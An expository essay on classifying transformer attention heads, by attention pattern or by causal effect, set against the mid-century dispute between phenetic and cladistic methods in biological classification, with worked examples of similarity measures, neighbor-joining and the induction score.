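# Classifying Attention Heads by Attention Pattern or by Causal Role

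## What is an attention head, and what about it can be classified?

An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information from some parts of a text to others. Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because of its size, has 144 heads, while the largest Llama 2 model has 5,120. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes, have named many kinds of head. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists more than a dozen, including a "rare words head" and a "single letter head".

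Some researchers group attention heads by which parts of the text they attend to, and others by how the model's answer changes when someone removes or alters the head. The two methods may not produce the same groups, and it isn't clear which to follow when they differ.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so "interpretability" might become "interpret" and "ability". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has an attention part, in which several heads run side by side, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons. The MLP processes information within one position in the text, while attention moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,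 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

Both parts read from and write to the residual stream. The usual account comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel. Each position has one running vector, which starts as the token's own vector. Every head and every MLP reads the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

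Most transformer code stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, which makes the heads look inseparable. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same as running each head alone and adding up the outputs. Each head therefore makes a separate contribution that a researcher can isolate, delete or swap.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

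A head first multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a "value" vector. For each position $i$ it then takes a weighted average of the values at $i$ and at all earlier positions. Finally it multiplies that average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

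The weights $A_{ij}$ make up the attention pattern, a table in which row $i$ shows how much position $i$ draws on each position up to and including itself. Two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce these weights by scoring every pair of positions. A function called softmax then turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Leaving out a constant scaling factor,

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

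The QK circuit, built around the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, built around $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes once it has attended. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show that the two are separate. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the QK circuits have no further effect, and each head applies a fixed linear map to whatever its frozen pattern selects.

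The separation between the QK and OV circuits also produces mistakes. In one-layer models, the same group found single heads that raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK circuit compares "keep" with "in" or "at", its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and no part of the head handles all three words together.

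An attention pattern thus describes one half of a head. Two heads can produce the same pattern on the same text but push the answer in opposite directions because their OV circuits differ. The pattern also changes with every text, so comparing heads by their patterns requires choosing the texts first. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that much information moved. When nothing in the text matches, heads often attend to a default token, typically the first one, whose value vector tends to be small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counted 35 to 63 percent of heads as attending to the first token in this way, depending on the model and the group of inputs.

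### What two heads can have in common

Researchers can compare only the weights of attention heads without running any text. Elhage and colleagues judged from the weights of the OV circuits that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy what they attend to. Heads can also be classified by their attention patterns. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts these patterns almost as if they were images, by their vertical lines, diagonals and squares.

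A third possibility is to compare heads' outputs, the vectors they write. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looks for heads whose outputs represent a concept similarly across prompt formats. Such a head can still have little effect on the answer, since later layers may make little use of what it writes. When the paper ranked heads by the consistency of their outputs and by their effect on the answer, the two top-20 lists had almost no heads in common.

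Finding a component's effect requires an intervention. Ablation removes the component's output or replaces it with an uninformative value, such as its average. Activation patching replaces the component's output on one input with its output on another. Both methods then measure the change in the model's answer.

Heads also develop gradually during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found heads that copied repeated sequences early in training but carried a summary of the task by the end. They found none that changed in the opposite direction.

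### The common labels

Six names recur throughout the literature.

- A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it.
- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it and makes that token likelier to come next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends from the second "cat" to "sat".
- A name-mover head attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it to the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found such heads in GPT-2 small, where they help to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
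- A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier token that the model is about to repeat and lowers its score. In the example of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), from *Copy Suppression*, it works against ending "All's fair in love and" with a second "love".
- A retrieval head attends to a fact somewhere in a long text while the model reproduces it word for word. The name comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*.
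- A function-vector head is one whose output, patched into a prompt with scrambled examples, helps to restore the correct answer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the idea.

"Previous-token" refers only to a head's attention pattern, although Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also describes an expected output, which is a record at each position of the token before it. "Function-vector" refers to a head's effect. Todd and colleagues selected these heads by patching alone and only later described where they attend.

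The other four labels mix the two. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two conditions. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated, and its output must raise that token's logit. Much later work checks only the first condition. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score is an average of attention weights, as is the score Lin and Chanin (2026) describe in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* for a public tool that finds induction heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* departs further from the definition. It assigns "roles" from attention statistics, and its induction criterion rewards attention to the earlier copy of the current token. Measuring attention to the token after that copy instead, as Olsson and colleagues do, changes the label of about one head in eight.

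The label "retrieval head" describes what a head does, but the test for it mostly measures attention. Wu and colleagues hide a sentence in a long text and ask the model to repeat it. A head's score is the share of the sentence's tokens that the head attended to most while the model was producing them. The score doesn't depend on what the head writes, so in principle a head could score well by attending to the right token and contributing nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore also switched off the top-scoring heads, which harmed retrieval badly, and far more than switching off random heads did. The score also counts only literal copying, so it may miss heads that fetch material the model then paraphrases, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the score to identify retrieval heads.

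Wang and colleagues found name-mover heads by first looking for heads with a direct effect on the answer and then examining what those heads attended to. They also found two heads that attend to names in the same way but make the model less likely to output them, which they called negative name-mover heads. McDougall and colleagues later studied one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and concluded that its effect on names was one case of copy suppression. That head therefore has two labels, one from a narrow task and one from general text. Its attention to names would not have distinguished it from the name-mover heads.

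The research notes *Attention Head Labels* treat all such names as hypotheses about a computation until someone has checked what the head writes and what happens when the head changes. This is sensible, especially for the induction and retrieval labels, because the usual score measures only part of what each name implies.

The word "behavior" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. In discussions of how to sort heads, it usually means the attention pattern. In *HeadVis*, for example, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) identify three "behaviors" of one head by inspecting which tokens attend to which. Olsson and colleagues use the word for copying a sequence, which includes the head's output. When McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9 percent of a head's behavior, they mean its effect on the model's predictions. For Wang and colleagues, a behavior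 can be something the whole model does, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John. Two researchers who both group heads "by behavior" can therefore produce different groups.

### What hangs on a label

People use a head's label to predict what it will do on untested text. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" back to "1" in 1776. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, and the examples suggested that the head handles them all. When the researchers tested each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

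Labels also influence where researchers spend their effort. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and found one head whose attention shifted more than any other's in all three forms it examined. But the head was causally inert, so editing it would not have reduced sycophancy. Its attention had shifted in response to something already present in the residual stream.

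Engineers also act on these labels. *CateKV* (2026) describes two systems, RazorAttention and DuoAttention, that divide heads into retrieval heads, which keep access to the full text, and "streaming" heads, which get a restricted form of attention that uses fewer computing resources. Mislabeling heads reduces accuracy. Some methods of compressing a model's working memory introduce factual errors, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the loss of retrieval heads.

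The third use is comparing models. Head 5 of layer 4 in one model has no special relationship to head 5 of layer 4 in another, so researchers need a description that applies across models. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads make up roughly 3 to 6 percent of all heads in every model they tested, across four model families. The positions of those heads correlated strongly between a base model and its fine-tuned descendants (above 0.8) and hardly at all between families (below 0.1). These comparisons are meaningful only if the score used to find retrieval heads picks out the same kind of head in each model.

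### Why the evidence is about heads

Most of the evidence concerns heads, although researchers could ask the same question about neurons or about learned features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that a separately trained network extracts. Todd and colleagues restricted their search to heads because these are the components that carry information between positions, so a task that depends on earlier text has to use them. Heads are also few enough to examine one by one. Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small recent model, has 192 heads, while the feature dictionary that Lin and Chanin list for just one of its layers has about 65,000 entries. *HydraHead* (2026) also points to past successes in studying heads, going back to early work that found positional, syntactic and rare-word heads and could delete most of the others with little loss in performance.

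A more basic reason is that neurons and features have no attention pattern. A researcher can record a neuron's activation and test its effect, but a neuron has no table showing where its information came from. The temptation to infer a component's job from such a table therefore arises only with heads.

Researchers focus on attention heads partly for convenience. Elhage and colleagues concentrated on attention partly because they had made much less progress with MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact while tracing their name-mover heads, but when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task they were studying.

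## Why did biologists disagree about classifying by overall similarity?

From the late 1950s to the 1980s, biologists argued over a choice similar to the one between attention patterns and causal roles. Some wanted to group organisms by how alike they are across as many features as possible. Others wanted to group them by common ancestry, which nobody can observe directly and which appearances can hide. Still others wanted to use both similarity and ancestry. The analogy to attention heads is loose, because a head's causal role isn't its ancestry, but most of what biologists learned about similarity applies to anything people score and compare.

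### Three schools

Until then, classification had depended heavily on specialists' judgment. In 1961 the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson listed eight steps that taxonomists follow, from selecting specimens to naming groups, and added that the work usually involved "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Sterner (2014) writes in *Well-Structured Biology* that almost all of the expert's practical knowledge lay in the backtracking. Two entomologists could classify insects by different procedures and principles, with no common standard for choosing between the results.

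Between June 1957 and July 1958, three groups of researchers independently published much the same remedy. The British microbiologist Peter Sneath had been trying to work out how many species belonged to *Chromobacterium*, a genus of soil and water bacteria. He recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986) that he read up on the theory and found "very little logic in how classifications were made". Arthur Cain, at Oxford, had studied land snails, which had left few fossils, and objected to evolutionary classifications based on so little evidence.

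Sneath and Robert Sokal of the University of Kansas wrote *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), which became the manifesto of the school now known as phenetics. In their procedure, a taxonomist first makes a table scoring each organism on as many characters as possible, leaving out any that follow logically from others. Every character gets equal weight. The taxonomist then computes a similarity for each pair of organisms, and a clustering algorithm turns the similarities into nested groups. Anyone who uses the same table and formulas will get the same groups, and any guesses about ancestry come afterwards.

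Sneath's reason for weighting characters equally was that a character seems important only because it goes along with many others. Milk glands seem to matter more than coat color because animals with milk glands also share hair, a single lower jawbone and three small bones in the ear. If a taxonomist scores all of those features equally, their combined importance shows up in the count without anyone having to decide on it beforehand. Sokal and Sneath also treated characters as a statistical sample from a much larger set of traits, ultimately the genome, so a classification should change less as more characters are added.

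Pheneticists drew on an ideal of the botanist J. S. L. Gilmour, who held that a natural classification is a general-purpose one, whose groups allow many predictions. Sorting animals into mammals and others predicts features that weren't used to define the groups, whereas sorting mushrooms into edible and poisonous predicts only whether they are safe to eat. Pheneticists expected groups based on many characters to allow many predictions, because members that share a large sample of traits should share most of the rest.

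The German entomologist Willi Hennig founded cladistics, but his 1950 book became widely read only after its English translation appeared in 1966. Hennig wanted every named group to be a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. Only some similarities are evidence for a clade. A feature inherited from a remote ancestor may survive in many scattered lineages, so sharing it is weak evidence that two species are closely related. A shared derived character, one that arose more recently and is absent outside the group, is evidence of a particular common ancestor.

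Farris (1983) gives the fullest defense of this method in *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*. He argues that a family tree should explain as much of the likeness among species as possible by inheritance. If 20 species share a feature and a tree puts them in one group, a single origin followed by inheritance explains every likeness among them. If the tree splits them into two distant groups of ten, the feature must have arisen twice, and the likeness between the groups is a coincidence. If it scatters them into 20 separate lines, inheritance explains none of the likeness. Farris therefore prefers the tree that requires the fewest separate origins, a rule known as parsimony. When ten independent characters join A to B and one joins B to C, parsimony pairs A with B, because that leaves one character as a coincidence instead of ten.

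Pheneticists complained that this was circular, since cladists used likenesses to build the tree and the tree to decide which likenesses were inherited. Hennig called this back-and-forth "reciprocal illumination" and conceded, quoting an ethnographer, that the charge of circularity "applies logically, but not to practical investigation". That answer is weak, but he had a better one in his auxiliary principle, which Farris identifies with parsimony. Cladists presume that each likeness is inherited until other evidence outweighs that presumption, so they don't need to know the tree in advance.

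The third school, evolutionary taxonomy, included Simpson and the ornithologist Ernst Mayr, who coined the word "cladist" in 1965. Mayr wanted a classification to record both the order in which lineages branched and how much each had changed since. Birds acquired many linked features when they began to fly, and a classification that records only branching leaves out the size of that change. Mayr also thought experienced taxonomists could tell reliable characters from unreliable ones, and he saw no merit in ignoring the difference. Sterner and Lidgard (2014) argue that Mayr and the pheneticists were both trying to formalize classification but had different ideas of what good work looks like.

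### A crocodile, a lizard and a bird

A small example shows how the schools come apart. The table scores three animals on seven characters.

| Character | Crocodile | Lizard | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-chambered heart | yes | no | yes |
| Gizzard | yes | no | yes |
| Feathers | no | no | yes |
| Wings | no | no | yes |
| Toothless beak | no | no | yes |
| Wishbone | no | no | yes |
| Warm blood | no | no | yes |

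The crocodile matches the lizard on five of seven characters and the bird on two. The lizard and the bird match on none. UPGMA, a standard clustering method, joins the most similar pair first, so it puts the crocodile with the lizard. It then treats the pair as one unit and averages their similarities to everything else. The bird joins last, with an average similarity to the pair of one seventh.

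A cladist discounts the table's five agreements between crocodile and lizard because they are all absences, and their distant ancestors lacked feathers and wishbones too. Five of the bird's features occur in no other column, so they can't show which of the other two animals is its closer relative. The remaining features, the heart and the gizzard, are derived characters that the crocodile shares with the bird, so the cladist groups those two together. Fossils and DNA also show that crocodiles and their kin are the closest living relatives of birds.

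Mayr would have accepted that family tree and still kept crocodiles among the reptiles, because the bird line has changed so much more. *Schools of Systematics*, a comparison chart for students, shows how much he had in common with the pheneticists here. Both used all shared characters and considered the degree of difference, while cladists did neither.

Which grouping predicts better depends on what we want to predict. A lizard is a better guide than a bird to how a crocodile responds to a cold night, but a bird is usually a better guide to the sequence of a crocodile gene. We therefore can't use Gilmour's test to choose between the groupings without first deciding which predictions matter.

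### Choosing characters and measuring likeness

The five-to-two result also depends on which characters are in the table. Feathers and wings are not independent, because feathers make up most of the surface of a bird's wing. Farris gives an extreme example of counting dependent characters separately, in which someone uses both the number of segments in an insect's foot and twice that number. Feathers and wings overlap less than that, since bats have wings without feathers and some dinosaurs had feathers without wings, but scoring them separately still counts part of one change twice. Merging them leaves the crocodile and the lizard with four agreements out of six, and the crocodile and the bird with two.

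The correction doesn't change the outcome here, but it easily could. Farris points out that giving a character a weight of three has the same effect as adding two characters with the same distribution. If a taxonomist counts the heart and the gizzard three times each, the crocodile agrees with the bird on 6 points out of 11 and with the lizard on 5. Adding four characters that crocodiles share with birds but not with lizards would give the same result. Pheneticists who refuse to assign weights therefore still weight characters when they decide which to include and how finely to divide them.

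Sokal and Sneath replied that their rule against logically redundant characters removes the worst cases, and that a large enough sample should dilute the rest. The rule helps, but it allows both feathers and wings, since neither follows logically from the other. A large sample helps only if it is unbiased, and nobody has a list of all an animal's characters to draw from.

Cladists need independent characters too, and Farris accepts weighting if the weights can be justified. When two characters are linked, logically or functionally, so that a coincidental likeness in one would produce one in the other, he counts the two coincidences as one. David Hull, a philosopher who reviewed the dispute in 1970, doubted that anyone could choose and score characters without relying on theory. For example, scoring a bird's wing against a crocodile's foreleg assumes that the two are versions of the same structure.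 Sneath later admitted that the 1963 book had glossed over homology, but said that he and Sokal had treated it in detail in their 1973 rewrite, *Numerical Taxonomy*.

The similarity formula matters as much as the choice of characters. The count of five out of seven includes shared absences as similarities. Another common measure, the Jaccard index, ignores shared absences and divides the number of features both animals have by the number that at least one of them has. The crocodile and the lizard then score zero, because the lizard has none of the seven features. The crocodile and the bird score two sevenths, so the clustering now joins the crocodile with the bird.

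Even that result depends on wording. If the taxonomist replaces "toothless beak" with "teeth" and "warm blood" with "cold blood", the facts about the three animals stay the same, but the crocodile and the lizard now share two features out of four, while the crocodile and the bird still share two out of seven. The crocodile and the lizard are again the more similar pair. The pheneticists' procedure is repeatable, as they promised, but repeating it only confirms what follows from one set of choices.

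### Convergence and unequal rates of change

Unrelated lineages can also evolve the same feature independently. A mouse has a four-chambered heart and warm blood but none of the other five features in the table, so it matches the crocodile on five of the seven. The lizard also matches the crocodile on five, although lizards are much more closely related to crocodiles than mice are.

Pheneticists replied that more characters would solve the problem. Convergence mostly affects features tied to one way of life, so a dolphin resembles a shark in outline but has the lungs, bones and milk of a mammal. A biologist who scores enough of its anatomy will find more similarities to mammals than to sharks. This is often true, but it depends on convergent similarity being a small or evenly spread part of the total. Farris argued that clustering works as a guide to ancestry only if every pair of species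 has roughly the same amount of convergent similarity, and he knew of no natural process that would keep those amounts roughly equal.

Parsimony does no better with the mouse if it is applied to these seven characters alone. With a frog, which has none of the features, as the outsider, the trees that need the fewest separate origins place the mouse closer to the bird than the lizard is. That is wrong, because the ancestors of mammals branched off before lizards, crocodiles and birds diverged. A cladist would look for more characters and examine the existing ones more closely. Farris notes that what seems to be one feature may turn out to be two. The main artery from the heart curves to the left in mammals and to the right in birds, which is some reason to think that the two hearts have separate histories.

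Critics concluded that because parsimony minimizes convergence, it works only where convergence is rare. Farris answered that a regression line minimizes the scatter of the points around it, but fitting one doesn't require assuming that the scatter is small. His comparison answers this simple objection but not the statistical version from Joseph Felsenstein, who showed that if some lineages change much faster than others, parsimony can favor a wrong tree, and adding characters makes this error more certain. Farris replied that nobody had shown Felsenstein's models of evolution to be realistic.

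Unequal rates of change cause more trouble for phenetics, and they explain the original result. The bird line gained five new features while the crocodile line gained none, so the crocodile still resembles the lizard. A taxonomist who infers ancestry from overall similarity has to assume that all lines change at about the same speed. Defenders of this assumption pointed to a good correlation between how alike two species are and how recently they diverged. Farris accepted the correlation but noted its scatter, which means that some species are exceptions, and a taxonomist who assumes the rule can't detect them. Even a uniform rate wouldn't be enough, because chance would still make some lines change more than others. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Anthony Edwards found in 1967 that clustering by similarity need not give the best tree under a uniform-rate model.

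This argument applies only to people who treat the clusters as a family tree. Some did, but Sokal and Sneath's central claim was about likeness, and it is true that the crocodile is more like the lizard in the seven characters.

The fault also lies partly in the clustering step, and one can repair that without giving up similarity scores. In 1987 Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei introduced neighbor-joining, which allows for lines that have changed unusually fast. Let $d(i,j)$ be the number of characters on which two of $n$ species differ, and let $r_i$ be the sum of the distances from species $i$ to all the others. The method joins the pair with the lowest value of

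$$Q(i,j) = (n-2)\,d(i,j) - r_i - r_j$$

The two subtracted terms correct for a species being far from all the others. With the frog as a fourth species, the crocodile's distances are 2 to the frog, 2 to the lizard and 5 to the bird, for a total of 9. The lizard's distances also total 9, and the bird's total 19. For the crocodile and the lizard, $Q = 2 \times 2 - 9 - 9 = -14$. For the crocodile and the bird, $Q = 2 \times 5 - 9 - 19 = -18$, which is lower. (The frog and the lizard also score −18, and joining them gives the same two pairs.) Neighbor-joining thus puts the crocodile with the bird, whereas UPGMA put it with the lizard using the same seven equally weighted characters.

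### Similar in what respect?

Philosophers raised a more general doubt about whether "overall similarity" means anything. The best-known version is Nelson Goodman's essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". Goodman argues in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation, that any two things are alike in some way, so calling them similar is empty until somebody says in what respect. After that, the word "similar" is unnecessary. Saying that a crocodile and a bird are similar in having four-chambered hearts just means that both have four-chambered hearts.

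Judging which things are more alike also requires deciding how much each property counts, and that changes with the person and the occasion. Goodman's example is luggage at an airport check-in desk. A bystander may notice shape and color, while the pilot cares about how heavy the bags are and the owner cares about where they are going, so the facts about the bags don't determine which two are most alike.

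Another of his examples applies to clustering, which starts from a table of how similar each pair is. One disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Every pair shares a color, but no color is common to all three. In the same way, every pair of organisms in a set can be similar even if no character is common to all of them. Pheneticists accepted such groups, but the name of such a group doesn't guarantee that a given member has any particular feature.

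The physicist Satosi Watanabe expressed this doubt mathematically in his "ugly duckling theorem". It shows that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things share the same number of properties, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The three animals can illustrate the proof. Combining just two characters, the four-chambered heart and feathers, with "and", "or" and "not" gives seven properties that at least one of the animals has.

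| Property | Animals that have it |
|---|---|
| Four-chambered heart but no feathers | crocodile |
| No four-chambered heart | lizard |
| Feathers | bird |
| No feathers | crocodile, lizard |
| Four-chambered heart | crocodile, bird |
| Both features or neither | lizard, bird |
| Either has feathers or doesn't | all three |

Among three things, each pair shares exactly two properties, one that belongs only to that pair and one that belongs to all three. In larger collections, too, every pair shares the same number of properties. Each possible property picks out a subset of the $n$ things, and every pair appears together in $2^{n-2}$ of those subsets.

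Sokal and Sneath's ban on redundant characters can't support the objection that "both features or neither" isn't a real character and that no taxonomist would score it, because which character is redundant depends on which ones are taken as basic. Someone who starts with "four-chambered heart" and "feathers" can derive "both or neither" and strike it out, but someone who starts with "four-chambered heart" and "both or neither" can do the same to "feathers". With the heart and feathers as the basic characters, the crocodile agrees with the lizard on one of the two, and the lizard agrees with the bird on none. With the heart and "both or neither", the crocodile and the lizard agree on none, and the lizard and the bird on one. Watanabe, in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), put his theorem in the same family as Goodman's puzzle about "grue", where the conclusion also changes with the vocabulary.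 "Grue" is an invented color word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

The philosophers of biology James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny concluded from this in 2008 that a classification based on overall similarity is "hopeless". Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, thinks that goes too far. He would keep the idea that similarity depends on shared properties but weight the properties by how natural or important they are, so that having feathers counts for more than "both or neither". This rescues similarity but gives up the pheneticists' hope of doing without judgments of importance. In practice, the pheneticists had already made such judgments when they chose what to measure. The theorem shows that counting shared properties can't have been what made their groups useful, but it doesn't show that the groups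 were useless.

### What was settled and what survived

The cladists won the argument about ancestry. Most biologists now expect a formally named group to be a clade, and computers and DNA sequencing have made it practical to infer family trees from far more characters than Hennig could have scored by hand. But many researchers have since replaced parsimony, which Farris defended, with statistical models of how characters change, much as Felsenstein had urged. Some cladists still object that nobody has shown that these models recover more accurate trees from real data.

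Biologists kept using similarity methods where they didn't need to know ancestry or where working it out more fully would take too much effort. Neighbor-joining is still used as a fast approximation when fuller methods would take too much computing. Botanists use phenetic techniques to separate closely related species that differ only slightly, and ecologists have adopted them for comparing communities. Sneath turned to identifying bacteria, where a laboratory needs to match a sample to a known group but doesn't need its ancestry. Sterner sees a wider influence in the pheneticists' treatment of characters as statistical data, and in the idea that the method of classifying is a subject of study in its own right.

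The pheneticists' worry about building theory into the evidence also persisted after their school declined. In the 1980s, pattern cladists, including Norman Platnick and Colin Patterson, kept Hennig's nested groups of shared characters but refused to assume anything about the evolutionary process that produced them. Platnick argued that a classification can test theories of evolution only if nobody used those theories to construct it. The pattern cladists didn't deny common descent, but they wanted to find the pattern before explaining it. Few biologists hold this view today, partly because critics doubted that anyone can observe characters without a theory of what to look for.

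Scholars still disagree about whether a single classification can serve every purpose, as Gilmour hoped, though the dispute is now mostly outside biology. An influential school in library and information science holds that every classification reflects some perspective and purpose. Botanists class both rice and bamboo as grasses, for example, but other disciplines put them in different groups. In *Is an all-purpose classification possible?*, Gnoli (2025) defends the older ideal against this view.

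## How are heads grouped by what they attend to?

To group attention heads by what they attend to, some researchers score every head on the same measurements and let an algorithm form the groups. Others write a rule in advance, such as "attends to the previous token", and label each head that satisfies it. Both methods rely mainly on attention patterns, which a model already computes whenever it processes text.

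### From attention patterns to clusters

Much of the early work examined BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. Unlike the models described so far, BERT lets a token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

Researchers first choose texts and record every head's attention pattern on them. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) used 1,000 Wikipedia passages and the 144 heads of the smaller BERT model. A passage of 128 tokens gives each head a 128 × 128 table of weights, so 1,000 passages give up to 16 million weights per head.

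*How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and colleagues, 2020) reduces these tables to 21 numbers for each of the 384 heads in the larger BERT model. Four measure the head's average attention to commas, full stops and BERT's two special marker tokens. One measures attention from a token to itself. The other 16 measure attention at increasing distances, in bands that each cover a sixteenth of the text. The numbers are averaged over 1,000 passages, so each head becomes a single point in a 21-dimensional space.

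The researcher also needs a measure of how different two heads are. For short lists of numbers, ordinary straight-line distance will do. Clark and colleagues compared the patterns directly. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of weights differ when each set sums to one, as the rows of a pattern do. For rows $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

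$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

The value is zero when two heads distribute their attention identically and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$, when they attend to no tokens in common. Clark and colleagues summed it over all tokens and used the sums to draw a two-dimensional map of the heads, where heads from the same layer tended to lie close together.

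Whether two heads are grouped together can depend on the measure. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the next. They never attend to the same token, so by Clark and colleagues' measure they are as different as two heads can be. Guan and colleagues ignore direction and group distances into wide bands, so the two heads get nearly the same 21 numbers.

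Guan and colleagues grouped the heads with k-means, which places a set number of centers among the points, assigns each head to the nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its group and repeats until nothing changes. The number of clusters must be chosen in advance, and they settled on four because a two-dimensional plot seemed to show four clumps. When they refitted the clusters on random halves of the data, about 95 percent of the heads stayed in the same group. Three or five clusters were also stable, but the researchers rejected those numbers because people couldn't tell the resulting patterns apart.

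Researchers then name the clusters by looking at examples. Guan and colleagues called theirs "diagonal" (attention to nearby tokens), "vertical" (every token attends to the same few tokens, usually punctuation or markers), "dense" (attention spread thinly over the text) and "dense and vertical". They then switched off one group at a time. Removing the diagonal heads lowered question-answering accuracy from 83 to 5 percent, while removing about as many dense heads lowered it by only 3 points. The clusters evidently differed in more than appearance, although removing a whole cluster can't show whether the heads inside it are interchangeable.

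People can also sort attention patterns themselves. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked through the model's patterns and defined five types, then labeled about 400 patterns by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. One type, "heterogeneous", was for patterns that fit none of the others. It held between 32 and 61 percent of the patterns, depending on the task, so the classification tells us little about a large share of them. The share of each type also depends on which part of the attention pattern is counted. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the count after removing the part of each pattern that has no influence on the head's output, which made vertical stripes rarer and diagonals and blocks more common.

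### The induction score

A rule replaces the clustering with one question about each head. The best-known rule uses the induction score, which Wang and colleagues define as the average attention from a token to the token that came after its first occurrence. The usual test text is a list of $T$ random tokens followed by the same list again. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, then

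$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} A_{i,\;i-T+1}$$

The token at position $i$ in the second copy first occurred at position $i-T$, so the head should attend to position $i-T+1$. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1.

In the text "a b c a b c", $T = 3$. The table shows one head's attention from the three tokens of the second copy. The weights that count are in bold.

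| From | a (1) | b (2) | c (3) | a (4) | b (5) | c (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (4) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| b (5) | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| c (6) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. If we moved the target one column to the left, to the earlier copy of the same token, the head would score only 0.1, so the wording of the rule matters. When Olsson and colleagues describe how they compute the score, they refer to tokens that "preceded" the earlier copy, which taken literally means the column to the left of that copy. This is presumably a slip, since it contradicts their definition of an induction head.

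*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) notes that random tokens keep ordinary word associations out of the measurement. The rule also works on any other text with repeated tokens. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) marks the target cells with ones in a table of zeros, then multiplies this table by the attention pattern to pick out their weights.

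Labeling a head from its score requires a cut-off. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, used 16 lists of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. They put the score expected by chance at about 0.008 and called a head an induction head if it scored above 0.3. For previous-token heads, they required an average attention of 0.5 to the token just before. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) repeated each list four times and found that about 3 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B scored at least 0.3, with some as high as 0.98. A head at 0.98 is easy to label, but 0.3 is not a natural boundary. In a study of frequency bands, changing the thresholds relabeled 7 to 35 percent of heads.

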